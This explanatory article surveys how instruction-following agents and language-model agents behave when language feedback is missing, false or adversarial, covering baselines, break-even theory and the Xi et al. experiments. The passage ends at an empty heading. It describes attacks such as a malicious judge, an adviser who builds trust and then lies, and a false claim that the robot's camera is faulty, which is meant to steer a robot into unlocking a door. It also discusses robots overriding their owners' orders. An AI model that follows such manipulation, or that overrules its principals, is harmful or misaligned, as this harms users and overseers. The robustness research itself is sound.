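# How instruction-following agents behave when language feedback is missing, misleading or hostile

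## Language feedback, the ways it fails, and what to compare against

An instruction-following agent is a computer program, sometimes in control of a robot, that takes a request in ordinary words and carries it out through a series of actions. Many of these agents also get help in words, such as a manual before they start, a correction when they go wrong, or a hint about the next step. Developers add this help to reduce trial and error. But the person who gives the hints may be absent, the manual may be out of date, and an attacker may write a false correction. How much worse does the agent do then, and does it do worse than an agent that never had the help?

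It is hard to measure how agents respond to missing, misleading or hostile language feedback, mostly because researchers use "feedback", "missing" and "baseline" to mean several different things. An agent can look safe under one definition and unsafe under another.

### An agent and the words it receives

A household robot has to put an empty bottle in the recycling bin. The bin opens in one of three ways (pressing a pedal, lifting the lid or grasping the handle), and the right way changes from one episode to the next. This example is adapted from HomeGrid, a simulated house laid out as a grid and one of four test environments in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024).

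At each time step t the robot receives an observation oₜ from its camera, a reward rₜ (say 1 once the bottle is in the bin, 0 before that) and a piece of language lₜ. It then chooses an action aₜ. Xi and colleagues describe such an agent as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the light of everything so far:

π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ contains all observations, rewards and language up to step t and all earlier actions.

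Training aims to maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, the sum of rewards over the episode, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. This formula does not prioritize camera input over language. Both are part of the history, and the agent learns during training how much weight to give each. A false message from step 3 can still influence the agent at step 10 if its memory reaches back that far.

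A robot can receive three kinds of language during a task. The goal instruction states what to achieve, such as "Put the bottle in the recycling bin." Guidance arrives before the robot starts and describes how to do the task, such as "The bin is in the kitchen and opens with a pedal." Language feedback responds to something the robot has done, such as "You have gone the wrong way." *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the goal and the guidance as separate inputs, and corrupts the guidance while keeping the goal clear and true. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a collection of eight sets of tasks for agents that learn from language feedback, separates instruction, observation and feedback instead. Its fullest instructions also contain enough information to work out the best behaviour, so they combine the goal and guidance in one string. Separating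 the two helps to explain why a robot failed, because a robot with a false goal may do exactly as asked and still not do what its owner wanted, whereas one with only false guidance still has a correct description of success.

Hindsight feedback evaluates a past action, and foresight feedback guides the next one. Xi and colleagues generate both using an expert program with access to the full state of the house. They compare the robot's last action with the expert's choice at that moment to produce the hindsight message ("You have gone the wrong way"), and they turn the expert's choice for the present moment into the foresight message ("Turn back"). Cheng and colleagues divide each type into positive and negative, and add a plain report of current performance as a fifth type. At the bin, the first four types might be "Finding the bin was good", "Lifting the lid was a mistake", "Press the pedal"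 and "Don't pull the handle".

Hindsight feedback usually carries less information than foresight feedback. In a corridor with two directions, "wrong way" implies the right way. But if a bin might open in any of three ways, "lifting was a mistake" still leaves two, and Xi and colleagues found that hindsight helped less in that case. A false foresight message names a wrong action, while a false hindsight message turns the robot away from something it did correctly. The robot might catch the false hindsight message, because its camera may have shown the lid rising.

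Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of agent. The first is a policy that learns from recorded trajectories, which are logs of observations, actions, rewards and messages that another program produced. It is often a Decision Transformer, a neural network that processes the log as a sequence and predicts the next action. How it responds to a message depends heavily on the messages in those logs.

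The other kind of agent is a large language model that a developer prompts to act. The model receives the goal, the permitted actions and the history as text, then writes its next action. In the widely used ReAct format, it alternates written reasoning with actions, and the surrounding program adds each result to the text. It can interpret almost any sentence without training on the task, but its tendency to rely on what it is told comes from general training unrelated to that task.

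### From accurate to adversarial

With accurate feedback, every message is true and somewhat useful. For example, the robot receives "Turn back" when the bin is behind it. This condition tests whether the agent uses language at all, and its score is the baseline for measuring later losses.

Empty feedback tests whether the robot can finish alone when the person stops talking. The robot still has an input for feedback, but the input has no content. Researchers implement this in different ways, which can affect the result. Xi and colleagues send an empty string. McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Is Feedback All You Need?*, trained agents with the sentence "No feedback available." at every step that triggered no comment. For the test without feedback, they instead used one randomly drawn vector of numbers, the same at every step.

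During training, comments came only when the environment blocked a move or the agent completed part of its goal, so "No feedback available." meant that neither had happened. The placeholder used at test time carries no information, and the agent probably never saw it in training. If performance drops, the cause could be the loss of the hints or the unfamiliar placeholder.

Redundant feedback is true but adds nothing ("You are holding the bottle"). Irrelevant feedback has no bearing on the task ("The curtains are blue"). Neither points to a wrong action, so this condition tests distraction, meaning whether the robot changes course merely because a message arrived. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) reports a test of "adversarial" feedback in which agents in a grid world received random English sentences at random moments. The sentences avoided words that occur in the real feedback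 and were not chosen to steer the agent. Despite its name, the test therefore measures tolerance of irrelevant language and does not test how agents respond to deliberately false feedback.

Misleading feedback is false or points to a wrong action, whatever the sender intended. Fu and colleagues classify faulty guidance by the origin of the fault, and their categories also work for feedback. Feedback is incorrect if it tells a robot to "lift the lid" of a bin that opens with a pedal. It is misaligned if it gave the bin's location correctly but someone has since moved the bin into the hall. The other two categories are incomplete guidance, which leaves out a step such as opening the bin, and underspecified guidance, which is too vague to act on ("deal with the bottle"). Neither is strictly misleading, although a missing step can look like a wrong one to the robot.

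Accidentally false feedback tests whether the agent checks what it is told against its own observations. The test is fair only if the task is still possible, so Fu and colleagues make sure that another route exists when roadworks block the recommended one. It also matters how long the error lasts. A robot has a chance to recover from one wrong hint if accurate ones follow, but it may not if every hint is wrong. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests lasting and temporary falsehood separately. Its feedback is mainly search results, which count as language feedback in a broad sense because they respond to the agent's queries.

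Adversarial feedback is misleading feedback from someone who wants the robot to fail or to serve another goal, such as leaving the bottle and unlocking the front door. An attacker may use the same sentence as an honest housemate, but chooses it to serve that aim. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) make this selection precise in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, where a second model, the judge, criticises a language model's answers. Their hypercritical judge objects to every answer, so it is sometimes right by accident. Their malicious judge objects only when the answer is correct, so an agent gains nothing from following it.

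An attacker can also use evidence to support misleading feedback. Ming and colleagues vary what the judge can use, from stock phrases of doubt to invented studies to real web pages that support a wrong answer. Adversarial tests measure how the agent copes with the worst message a given sender can find. An average over random mistakes doesn't give an upper limit on the damage such a message can do.

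Xi and colleagues tested their agents with "disturbed feedback", a mixture of redundant, irrelevant and misleading language that includes wrong actions and wrong objects. If this mixture has only a mild effect, the single score can't show whether the agent resists falsehood or much of the mixture was harmless.

### Which baseline?

Suppose misleading feedback reduces the number of tasks the household robot finishes to 55 in 100. Whether this is "below the baseline" depends on which robot is used as the baseline.

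The no-language baseline is the score of a separate agent trained without the language channel. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum and colleagues train such an agent by keeping the network design and hiding the feedback inputs, so the agent has only its goal instruction and its images. The withheld-language condition takes guidance or feedback away from the same agent that received the bad messages. Zhang and colleagues do this with prompted language models. They hold the prompt, the permitted actions and the decoding settings (the rules for choosing each word) constant, and vary only whether the returned evidence is faithful, misleading or absent.

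The two comparisons can disagree, as in this invented example. The separate robot without language finishes 50 of 100 tasks. The language-trained robot finishes 85 with accurate feedback, 70 with no feedback, and 55 with misleading feedback. When misled, it passes the comparison with the separate robot by 5 tasks but fails the comparison with its own no-feedback score by 15. Training with hints evidently made it better at the tasks even without them, and the misleading messages then removed most of that advantage. A developer who looks only at the no-language baseline would call this robot robust, even though its owner would do better to switch the channel off whenever the messages are bad.

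Three measures distinguish these issues. A is the success rate with accurate language, B the rate with bad language, W the rate with language withheld, and N the rate of the separate no-language agent.

- The gain from accurate language is A − W.
- The loss from bad language is A − B.
- The difference from each baseline is B − N for the separate agent and B − W for the same agent in silence.

The loss minus the gain equals W − B, so bad language is worse than silence exactly when the loss is larger than the gain. Zhang and colleagues call this value inversion. The table adds two more invented robots to the one above.

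| Success in 100 tasks | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate no-language robot (N) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accurate feedback (A) | 85 | 85 | 50 |
| Feedback withheld (W) | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Misleading feedback (B) | 55 | 40 | 50 |
| Gain, A − W | 15 | 65 | 0 |
| Loss, A − B | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Difference from no-language robot, B − N | +5 | −10 | 0 |
| Difference from silence, B − W | −15 | +20 | 0 |

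Robot 2 gives the opposite result. It learned to wait for a hint before each move, so it does almost nothing without messages and gets more done even when they are misleading. Its positive difference from silence therefore doesn't show good judgement. The withheld-language condition is a fair baseline only if the agent can work without messages, which we can check by comparing W with N.

Which baseline to use also depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to train with language at all needs N. An operator with a finished agent and a channel that may be unreliable needs W and an estimate of how often the channel is right, because below some break-even reliability the agent does better by ignoring it. N is almost never available for prompted language models, because developers don't train a second large model that cannot read messages. With either baseline, a small gap may be noise.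 If the figures for Robot 1 came from just 100 independent tasks per condition, the standard error of its five-point lead over the separate robot would be about seven points.

Success rates also don't show whether the robot had anything better to go on than the message. If the bin is still out of sight, planning to lift the lid because somebody said so is reasonable. If the robot can see the pedal, the same plan is over-reliance, which means following language even where the agent's own observations would have served it better. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, separate these cases with two rates. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent carries corrupted content from a tool, such as a web search, into its final answer. The override rate is the same share among questions that the agent gets right in at least two of three attempts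 without the tool. A high adoption rate isn't necessarily a fault, since agents use tools to learn what they don't know, but a high override rate is much harder to excuse because the agent can usually answer those questions correctly on its own.

### Robustness and responsiveness

Robot 3 in the table loses nothing to misleading feedback because it does the same thing whatever the words are. It would still finish 50 tasks if an attacker wrote the feedback. This is instruction insensitivity, behaviour that hardly changes when the language changes. A report that gave only the loss would rank Robot 3 first and omit the sign of its insensitivity, which is its gain of zero.

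So a measure of robustness needs a measure of responsiveness next to it. Ming and colleagues use a recovery score, which is the share of initially wrong answers that an agent corrects after feedback. For the household robot, this would be the share of wrong turns that it corrects after somebody objects. Training can also improve one quality at the expense of the other. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that language models trained only to resist persuasion lost the ability to accept correct answers from others.

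McCallum and colleagues found that the performance of their language-trained agents collapsed when feedback was random or missing. They interpret this partly as a sign that the agents had been using the feedback, though they grant that a deployed agent ought to cope better. That seems right, but the collapse alone doesn't show that the agents understood the messages, because the agents might have come to depend on just the presence of familiar sentences.

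A direct check is to stop the robot in front of the bin, send "press the pedal" in one run and "lift the lid" in another, and compare what it does next. A robot that ignores language does the same thing in both runs, while one that trusts every message follows whichever it receives. A robot that weighs the message against what its camera shows will press the pedal in both runs if it can see the pedal, so it can't be told apart from one that ignores language. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the check with the pedal hidden, when a responsive robot should follow the message. Recording the robot's actions is also better than recording its final success rate, because a robot that tries the lid, fails, and then presses the pedal in time still finishes the task, and the success rate would not show the effect of the false hint.

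## Theory: when following unreliable language is worse than ignoring it

Suppose the recycling bin opens in only two ways, with a pedal or with a lid, and both are equally common. The robot alone picks the right way with probability q. An adviser sends one message, either "press the pedal" or "lift the lid", and is right with probability p. A robot that always follows the adviser succeeds with probability p, so following is worse than ignoring whenever p is below q. This can happen even when the adviser is right more often than a coin toss. If q is 0.7 and p is 0.6, the messages carry information, but a robot that obeys them completes on average ten fewer tasks in every hundred than one that ignores them.

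### Weighing two sources

A robot can do better than always following or always ignoring a message if it weighs the message against its own view. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives the best rule for combining sources whose errors are independent and whose reliability is known. Each source's vote for an action has weight log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the source is right, and the action with the larger total wins. The weight is 0 for a source that is right half the time, 1.39 at a reliability of 0.8, and 2.94 at 0.95. At 0.3 the weight is −0.85, so the message counts as a vote for the opposite action.

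With only two sources, each of which is better than chance and whose reliability is the same on every task, this rule follows the better one. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) analyzes this case and finds a success rate equal to the better source's. Weighing the sources helps when the robot's certainty varies from task to task. Suppose the camera shows the mechanism clearly in half of all episodes and shows nothing in the other half. On its own, the robot is right 95% of the time when it can see the mechanism and 50% of the time when it has to guess, so it completes 72.5% of tasks.

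| Share of correct messages | Ignore | Always follow | Weigh, p known | Weigh as if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| 0.8 | 72.5 | 80 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 0.5 | 72.5 | 50 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.3 | 72.5 | 30 | 82.5 | 62.5 |

The "always follow" column also describes a robot that learned p = 1. It gives the message infinite weight, so no camera evidence can override it. When the true p is 0.3, this robot finishes 30 tasks, compared with 72.5 if it received no messages. A robot that learned 0.8 also overestimates the adviser, but it follows the message only when it can't see, and it finishes 62.5. If the robot had learned 0.99, the message would outweigh one clear look at the bin (4.60 against 2.94) but not two independent looks. Infinite weights also occur in practice. Berend and Kontorovich estimate reliability from a record of past answers, and a source with a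 short, perfect record gets an estimate of exactly 1. For short records they use the estimate minus one half as the weight, which is always finite.

On average, the robot that knows p does at least as well as the one that ignores the adviser, even when most messages are false. This follows from a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. As *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) restates it, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected success. The agent can still take the action it would have taken without the message, so reading the message can't make its best choice worse on average. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for agents that choose actions based on a growing history of observations.

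But the average in Good's theorem uses the agent's own probabilities. *When Ignorance is Bliss* considers an agent whose starting probabilities may be wrong, and shows that with few observations it can do better by ignoring information than by updating on it. So when an agent does worse with an honest but fallible adviser than without one, it is using the messages badly. The simplest explanation is that it has misjudged the adviser's reliability or its own.

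### The break-even point

Nobody can read p and q off a neural network, but an operator can measure success rates. Let A, B and W again be the rates with accurate, bad and withheld language. If a share r of episodes has accurate language and the rest has bad language, the expected success rate is rA + (1 − r)B. Setting this equal to W gives the break-even reliability:

r* = (W − B) / (A − B)

For Robot 1 in the earlier table (A = 85, B = 55, W = 70), r* is 15/30, so its owner should switch the channel off if fewer than half of the episodes have accurate feedback. In the two-action case, a robot that always follows has A = 1 and B = 0, so r* equals q. For Robot 2, which barely moves without hints, r* is −20/45. Because this is negative, switching the channel off never helps, even if every message is wrong. For the decision whether to train with language at all, N, the score of the separate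 no-language robot, replaces W. Robot 2's r* is then 10/45, so training it with language helps only if more than about 22% of episodes will have accurate feedback.

The formula applies to whole episodes, and using it for single messages can be badly misleading. Suppose an episode contains ten messages and one false message does as much damage as ten. If each message is right 90% of the time, all ten are right in only 35% of episodes, which puts Robot 1 below its break-even point. To break even, it would need about 93% of messages to be right. Errors may also cluster on the tasks where the robot most needs help.

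Advice can be right most of the time and still not help a learner. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), a simulated learner did about as well with advice that was right 80% of the time as it would have done alone, while advice that was right 95% of the time brought it close to a learner with perfect advice. This result applies to advice given during learning. The discussion of experiments on flawed guidance covers break-even values for language-model agents.

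### Why training can remove the habit of checking

A robot can learn to act as if p were 1 if it is trained by imitation on feedback that is always correct. Training minimizes the average of −log π(a*ₜ | hₜ), where a*ₜ is the expert's action at step t. If the feedback in every training episode names that action, a policy that copies the message gets a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Checking the message against the camera would lower the loss only if the message and the expert's action sometimes differed, and in these data they never do.

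Copying is also probably easier to learn than recognizing a pedal in an image. Once copying has brought the loss close to zero, little error remains to train the visual part of the network. The robot may then trust language blindly and recognize objects poorly, and the training loss will not reveal either problem. This could happen with the expert-generated foresight messages of Xi and colleagues, if the expert's choice is also the training target. But they report that varied, informative language helps agents generalize and adapt to new tasks, so there are good reasons to train this way.

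The argument depends on the training feedback being perfect. If a tenth of the training messages were false, while the target stayed the expert's true action, the best policy would give a message a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. A clear view of the bin, with a weight of 2.94, would then outweigh a message that contradicted it. The intervention studies address whether a real network learns this from such data.

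An empty message contains no false claim, so it does harm differently. In the log-odds rule, a missing message has weight zero and the robot relies on its own view. A neural network has no such rule built in. It turns every input into numbers, even an empty string or a placeholder, and training determines its response only to inputs like those in the training data.

A simple policy might add up evidence for pressing the pedal: +10 if the message names the pedal, −10 if it names the lid, and +0.2 or −0.2 from the camera. If the placeholder for a missing message enters as +5, the total is 4.8 or 5.2, and the robot presses the pedal more than 99% of the time whatever the camera shows. If the placeholder enters as exactly 0, the robot chooses the right action only about 55% of the time when the camera is right. The robot fails in the first case because the placeholder is unfamiliar, and in the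 second because it never properly learned to use the camera. Mixing silent episodes into training could address both problems.

### Estimating how far to trust a teacher

An agent that weighs its adviser needs a figure for p. Policy shaping, a method that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), introduced, makes that figure an explicit setting. Their algorithm, Advise, is for an agent that learns from reward and also hears "right" or "wrong" after some of its actions, a minimal form of hindsight feedback. Each label agrees with the best action with probability C, the teacher's consistency. If an action has collected d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is the best action, judged from its own labels, is

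Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C = 0.8, a lead of one label gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. This is the log-odds rule again, since each label adds or subtracts log(C/(1 − C)). Advise then multiplies the teacher's probabilities by the agent's own. Suppose experience gives the pedal a probability of 0.7 and the labels give the lid 0.8. The products are 0.14 for the pedal and 0.24 for the lid, so after rescaling, the robot lifts the lid with probability 0.63.

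Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, varying how often the teacher gave feedback and how often it was right. Across eight combinations, their method, Advise, scored about as well as or better than the same learner without feedback. Control Sharing, an earlier method that lets the teacher's advice decide the agent's actions for a time, scored below that learner in three of the eight.

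They also deliberately gave Advise wrong estimates of the teacher's consistency, C. When the true consistency was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, while an estimate of 1.0 made learning faster. The robot in the table above did badly when it assumed p = 1, but this teacher was right far more often than not and kept giving labels, so the majority label for an action would usually have been correct even though some single labels were wrong. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can still lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

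*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates each trainer's consistency while the agent learns. With eight simulated trainers whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, this clearly beat both assuming 0.8 for everybody and learning without trainers. A trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, once the agent knows which it has. To find out, the agent needs something to check the trainer's feedback against, and during learning it can use rewards. A robot that gets no rewards at test time has only its own observations, and if training left it poor at using them, it can't tell a good adviser from a bad one.

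### Obeying a human who makes mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that, unlike the robot discussed so far, doesn't know what success looks like and has to learn what a human wants from the human's orders. The human and the robot share one reward, a weighted sum of features of each action (such as how far the robot walks or how much noise it makes), but only the human knows the weights. At each step the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The human is "noisily rational", which means that better orders are more likely but mistakes happen. The probability of an order is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of the ordered action and a larger β means a more erratic human. Most of the analysis assumes that one step has no effect on the next.

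The robot's autonomy advantage is its expected gain over blind obedience. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot, which averages over the preferences that the orders so far make plausible, never has a negative advantage. The reasoning resembles Good's, because the robot can always choose to obey. They also prove that this robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that always obeys gives up reward. With a more erratic human, the robot can eventually gain more over blind obedience, but this takes longer because his orders are poorer evidence of what he wants.

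These results assume that the robot's model of the human is right, and the effects of a wrong model depend on how it is wrong. Suppose the owner keeps ordering the long way round because a baby is asleep near the short one, and the robot's model has no feature for noise. The orders look like mistakes to the robot, so it overrules them. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than it. A wrong value of β changed the actions of the best robot but not those of a simpler one that acts on the preferences most likely to have produced the orders.

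The simpler robot can also check for signs that its model is wrong. If the model is right, the robot should almost always agree with an order when it estimates preferences from that order alone. Milli and colleagues therefore have it obey the first ten orders while checking how often it agrees, and keep obeying if it agrees too rarely. When features were missing, this robot did better than one without the check, and when none were missing it did as well.

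They advise erring on the side of obedience until the models are better. This seems right for an owner's orders, but it doesn't apply to every sentence that reaches the robot, because the proofs assume the sender wants what the robot is supposed to want. A hint about the pedal also differs from an order because it is a claim about the bin, which the robot may be able to check with its camera, whereas the owner knows his own preferences best.

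### When the adviser chooses where to lie

The break-even formula accounts for how often language is bad, but not for an adversary choosing which episodes it is bad in. If 90 of Robot 1's 100 episodes have accurate feedback and the errors fall at random, the robot finishes about 82 tasks by following the feedback, compared with 70 when it gets none. If an attacker writes the other ten messages and one of them gets the robot to unlock the front door, the number of finished tasks hardly changes, but a burglar can get into the house.

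Past reliability doesn't help much either, since an attacker can be honest for a hundred episodes so that the robot believes him in the next one. This works better than always lying, because a robot that tracks accuracy can reverse the advice of someone who always lies. Good's theorem gives no guarantee here, because it requires that the state of the world not depend on what the agent does. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* notes that this condition can fail in games, and the robot is in a game when an attacker adjusts his lies to how much it trusts him.

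Computer scientists who study algorithms with untrusted advice therefore look for guarantees instead of averages. Their standard example is ski rental. A skier pays 1 a day to rent or B once to buy, and has only a forecast of how many days the season will last. The algorithm's score is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible in hindsight, so the lowest and best score is 1. An algorithm is c-consistent if its score is at most c whenever the forecast is exact, and r-robust if its score is at most r whatever the forecast.

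Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, which first appeared in 2018, start with a skier who simply believes the forecast. She is 1-consistent, but if the forecast promises a short season and the season goes on and on, she rents forever and the ratio has no limit. They then add a setting λ between 0 and 1, where a small λ means more trust. If the forecast is long, she buys on about day λB, and if it is short, on about day B/λ. This skier is (1 + λ)-consistent and (1 + 1/λ)-robust. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give a proof that no deterministic algorithm can improve on this:

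**Theorem.** Let λ be a number between 0 and 1. If a deterministic algorithm for ski rental with a forecast is (1 + λ)-consistent, then its robustness (its worst-case ratio) is at least 1 + 1/λ.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose skis cost 100, λ is 0.1 and the forecast is 200 days. If the forecast is right, the best choice is to buy at once for 100, so consistency allows the skier to spend at most 110, and she must buy by day 11. The adversary ends the season on the day she buys. If that is day 11, she has paid 10 in rent and 100 for skis, when renting throughout would have cost 11, so the ratio is 10. Buying earlier makes the ratio worse, and as the price of skis grows, the bound approaches the theorem's figure of 11.

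Without a forecast, the best deterministic algorithm guarantees a ratio of 2. For every λ below 1, the consistency 1 + λ is below 2 and the robustness 1 + 1/λ is above it. So a deterministic algorithm that guarantees better than 2 when the forecast is right must have a guarantee worse than 2 when it is wrong. Randomizing the day of purchase reduces this tradeoff but doesn't remove it. Wei and Zhang show that a randomized algorithm that guarantees 2 in the worst case can't do better than about 1.39 with a perfect forecast, while the best randomized algorithm without a forecast guarantees about 1.58.

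*Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) extends the trade-off to a problem in which advice arrives as a sequence of bits, which is closer to a stream of hints than a forecast of a season's length is. An algorithm with a good pair of guarantees can still perform poorly when the advice is slightly wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites a proof that in one-way trading, where a trader converts currency at changing prices, every algorithm with an optimal pair is brittle, meaning that a small error in the forecast can undo its good performance.

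Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, extend the idea to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step as its state changes. Their agent has a trusted baseline policy, whose worst-case guarantee is ROB, and an untrusted adviser that suggests an action at each step. The agent starts from the baseline's action and moves a fraction λ of the way towards the suggestion. Here a larger λ means more trust. If D is the size of the action space, the agent is (1 + O((1 − λ)D))-consistent and (ROB + O(λD))-robust, and Li and colleagues prove that this procedure can't achieve a lower order of error on both measures at once. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (2021) finds a similar trade-off for an agent that is still learning the task.

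The trade-off improves considerably if the adviser also forecasts each action's costs. The agent compares these forecasts with the costs it then incurs, and moves less far towards the suggestion as the discrepancies add up. With a suitable setting, the agent is 1-consistent, and its robustness exceeds ROB only by an amount that shrinks as the task gets longer. In the household, the robot can't check "turn left" until it is too late, but "turn left and you'll pass the fridge after two steps" lets it detect a bad adviser early. Li and colleagues assume smooth costs, a cost reading at every step and a sound baseline policy to stay close to, which a robot that learned to wait for hints doesn't have.

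### What free-form language breaks

Every model above treats a message as a vote for an action, a label or a number, but a sentence has to be interpreted before it can be used this way. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) adapts policy shaping by turning written advice into probabilities over actions, then applying the usual multiplication. But "the lid sticks a bit" could mean pull harder or use the pedal, and a true sentence that the robot misreads does the same damage as a false one. The p in the formulas therefore measures the combined reliability of the adviser and the interpreter.

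A single p is also unlikely to be enough. The same housemate may be right about where the bin is and wrong about how it opens, so a record of good directions is little evidence that his advice on lids is reliable. In ski rental, the natural measure of a forecast's error is the difference in days between the forecast and the outcome. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between "lift the lid" and "lift the lid gently", though following one may break the bin and following the other may not.

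The independence assumption fails in ordinary situations. An adviser who relies on the robot's own description of the room will repeat the robot's mistakes, and a critic built from the same language model as the agent may well share its errors. If the robot hears one rumour with reliability 0.8 from two people, the log-odds rule counts it twice and gives a probability of 0.94. Human teachers also adjust their feedback to the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people training a virtual dog tended to praise an action if the dog had behaved badly before and to criticize the same action otherwise. Their praise meant something like "better than last time", but an algorithm such as Advise would treat it as a claim that the action was the best one available. Silence can be misread too, since an owner who speaks up only when something goes wrong is giving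 approval by saying nothing.

Language feedback can also be about reliability, as in "Your camera is faulty today, so go by what I tell you." This is good advice if it is true, but if it is false, a robot that accepts it will ignore camera evidence that might have exposed the next lie. In the two-source model, the adviser cannot change the weight given to each source, but a language-model agent reads the adviser's claim in the same stream of text as the evidence it is supposed to weigh.

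## Agents trained with language feedback and tested with empty or disturbed feedback

In 2024, Xi and colleagues ran an early direct test of how trained agents behave when their feedback disappears or goes wrong. They trained small neural networks with accurate feedback in four simulated environments, then removed the feedback or replaced it with messages that were partly false. They report that in both cases the networks did about as well as networks trained without feedback, or better. They conclude that their agent doesn't rely too heavily on language and can withstand misleading information. The evidence that it doesn't rely too heavily on language is fairly good, but the evidence that it can withstand misleading information is weak, mainly because the test doesn't show the agent rejecting a false message.

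### A network that predicts the next action

The agent is a Decision Transformer, a 2021 design that treats choosing actions as a prediction problem. It trains on logs of past episodes. Each step in a log has a return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The network learns to predict the logged action from the return-to-go, the current observation and the earlier steps. At test time the user enters a high return-to-go, and the network picks an action that tended to precede high returns in the logs. Suppose the logged robots that turn left at the end of a corridor finish with a return of 1, and those that turn right finish with 0. If the user enters 1, the agent turns left.

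In the Language-Teachable Decision Transformer, Xi and colleagues add a message to each step and put a short task description before the sequence. The agent reads only the last ten steps (twelve in one environment), so a false message leaves its input after that many steps, though the robot may still be in the wrong room. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each message into a vector. Its weights stay fixed, so the agent learns only which actions go with which vectors, not what the words mean. The agent is tiny by current standards, with three to five layers.

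These agents probably learned little from the return-to-go about which actions were good. An expert program corrected the mistakes in the logs, so most of the logs presumably end in success and have similar returns. In a comparable setup, McCallum and colleagues found that adding returns based only on final success raised the success rate from 12.7% to 13.7%. Language feedback can show which actions were good because it refers to individual actions.

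### Turning expert actions into messages

The four environments differ in what the agent sees and has to do. HomeGrid, the simulated house, shows the agent images. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, in which the agent reads descriptions of its surroundings. In Messenger, a grid world, the agent has to take a message from one character to another while avoiding enemies, and a written manual describes each character's role. MetaWorld simulates a robot arm, which here has to put a wrench on a peg.

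| Environment | Training logs | Hindsight templates | Foresight templates | Rewordings of each template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | 100 | 20 | 9 | 70 |
| ALFWorld | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 200 |
| Messenger | 20,000 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| MetaWorld | 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 180 |

(The appendix to the paper gives the numbers of logs for Messenger and MetaWorld the other way round.)

To make a log, Xi and colleagues run two programs together. One moves the robot and makes some deliberate mistakes. The other, the expert, only supplies the actions on which the hindsight and foresight messages are based. In their example, the robot walks away from a bin when it should press the pedal, and receives messages that it has gone the wrong way and should turn back. After it turns back, it receives "You are doing well so far" and "Pedal to open the recycling bin." The log records the messages and the robot's actions,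 including its mistakes.

GPT-4 then reworded every template in many ways, keeping the information the agent gets the same. For instance, "Turn back" became "Make a 180-degree turn right now." For HomeGrid, this turned 29 templates into about 2,000 sentences, and the program picks a suitable one at random at each step.

Xi and colleagues trained five agents for each environment. One received no feedback, three received feedback from fixed templates (hindsight, foresight or both), and the fifth received both types in varied wording. The baseline without feedback is called "no-language", but it still reads the task description, and in Messenger it also gets the manual.

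### What accurate feedback adds

During testing, GPT-4 acts as a human helper. It sees the true state of the environment, the history and the two template messages, then decides whether to speak and how to phrase its message. It might combine praise and a hint, as in "Good effort, but the fruit is in the kitchen area", or stay silent if the agent is doing well. Each agent completes five runs of 100 episodes.

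Averaged over the four environments, the no-language agent scored 37.95%, the agent with both kinds of template 47.81%, and the agent with varied wording 57.95%. These appear to be average rewards expressed as percentages, which are not quite success rates because agents in HomeGrid and ALFWorld also earn rewards for some subgoals. Varying the wording added 10.14 points, about as much as the 9.86 points added by the templates themselves.

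Xi and colleagues ranked the tasks by how often agents without feedback completed them, and measured how much feedback raised a score that penalizes wasted steps. Feedback helped most on moderately difficult tasks and did little for the easiest and hardest. An average over all tasks therefore probably understates how much feedback, true or false, matters on the tasks it affects most.

They also varied how often the agent received feedback. At each step, it received a message with a fixed probability, such as 20% or 40%, and an empty string otherwise. The messages were paraphrases that hadn't appeared in training. In all four environments, scores rose steadily as messages became more frequent. This rules out complete instruction insensitivity, because an agent that ignored feedback would score the same at every frequency. It also means that the agent performs worse when messages stop.

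The steady performance is also reassuring because the agent had probably never seen an empty string before. Its training logs contain a message at every step. The unfamiliar placeholder could have completely disrupted the network, but performance did not drop suddenly when some messages were missing.

### When true feedback comes in unfamiliar words

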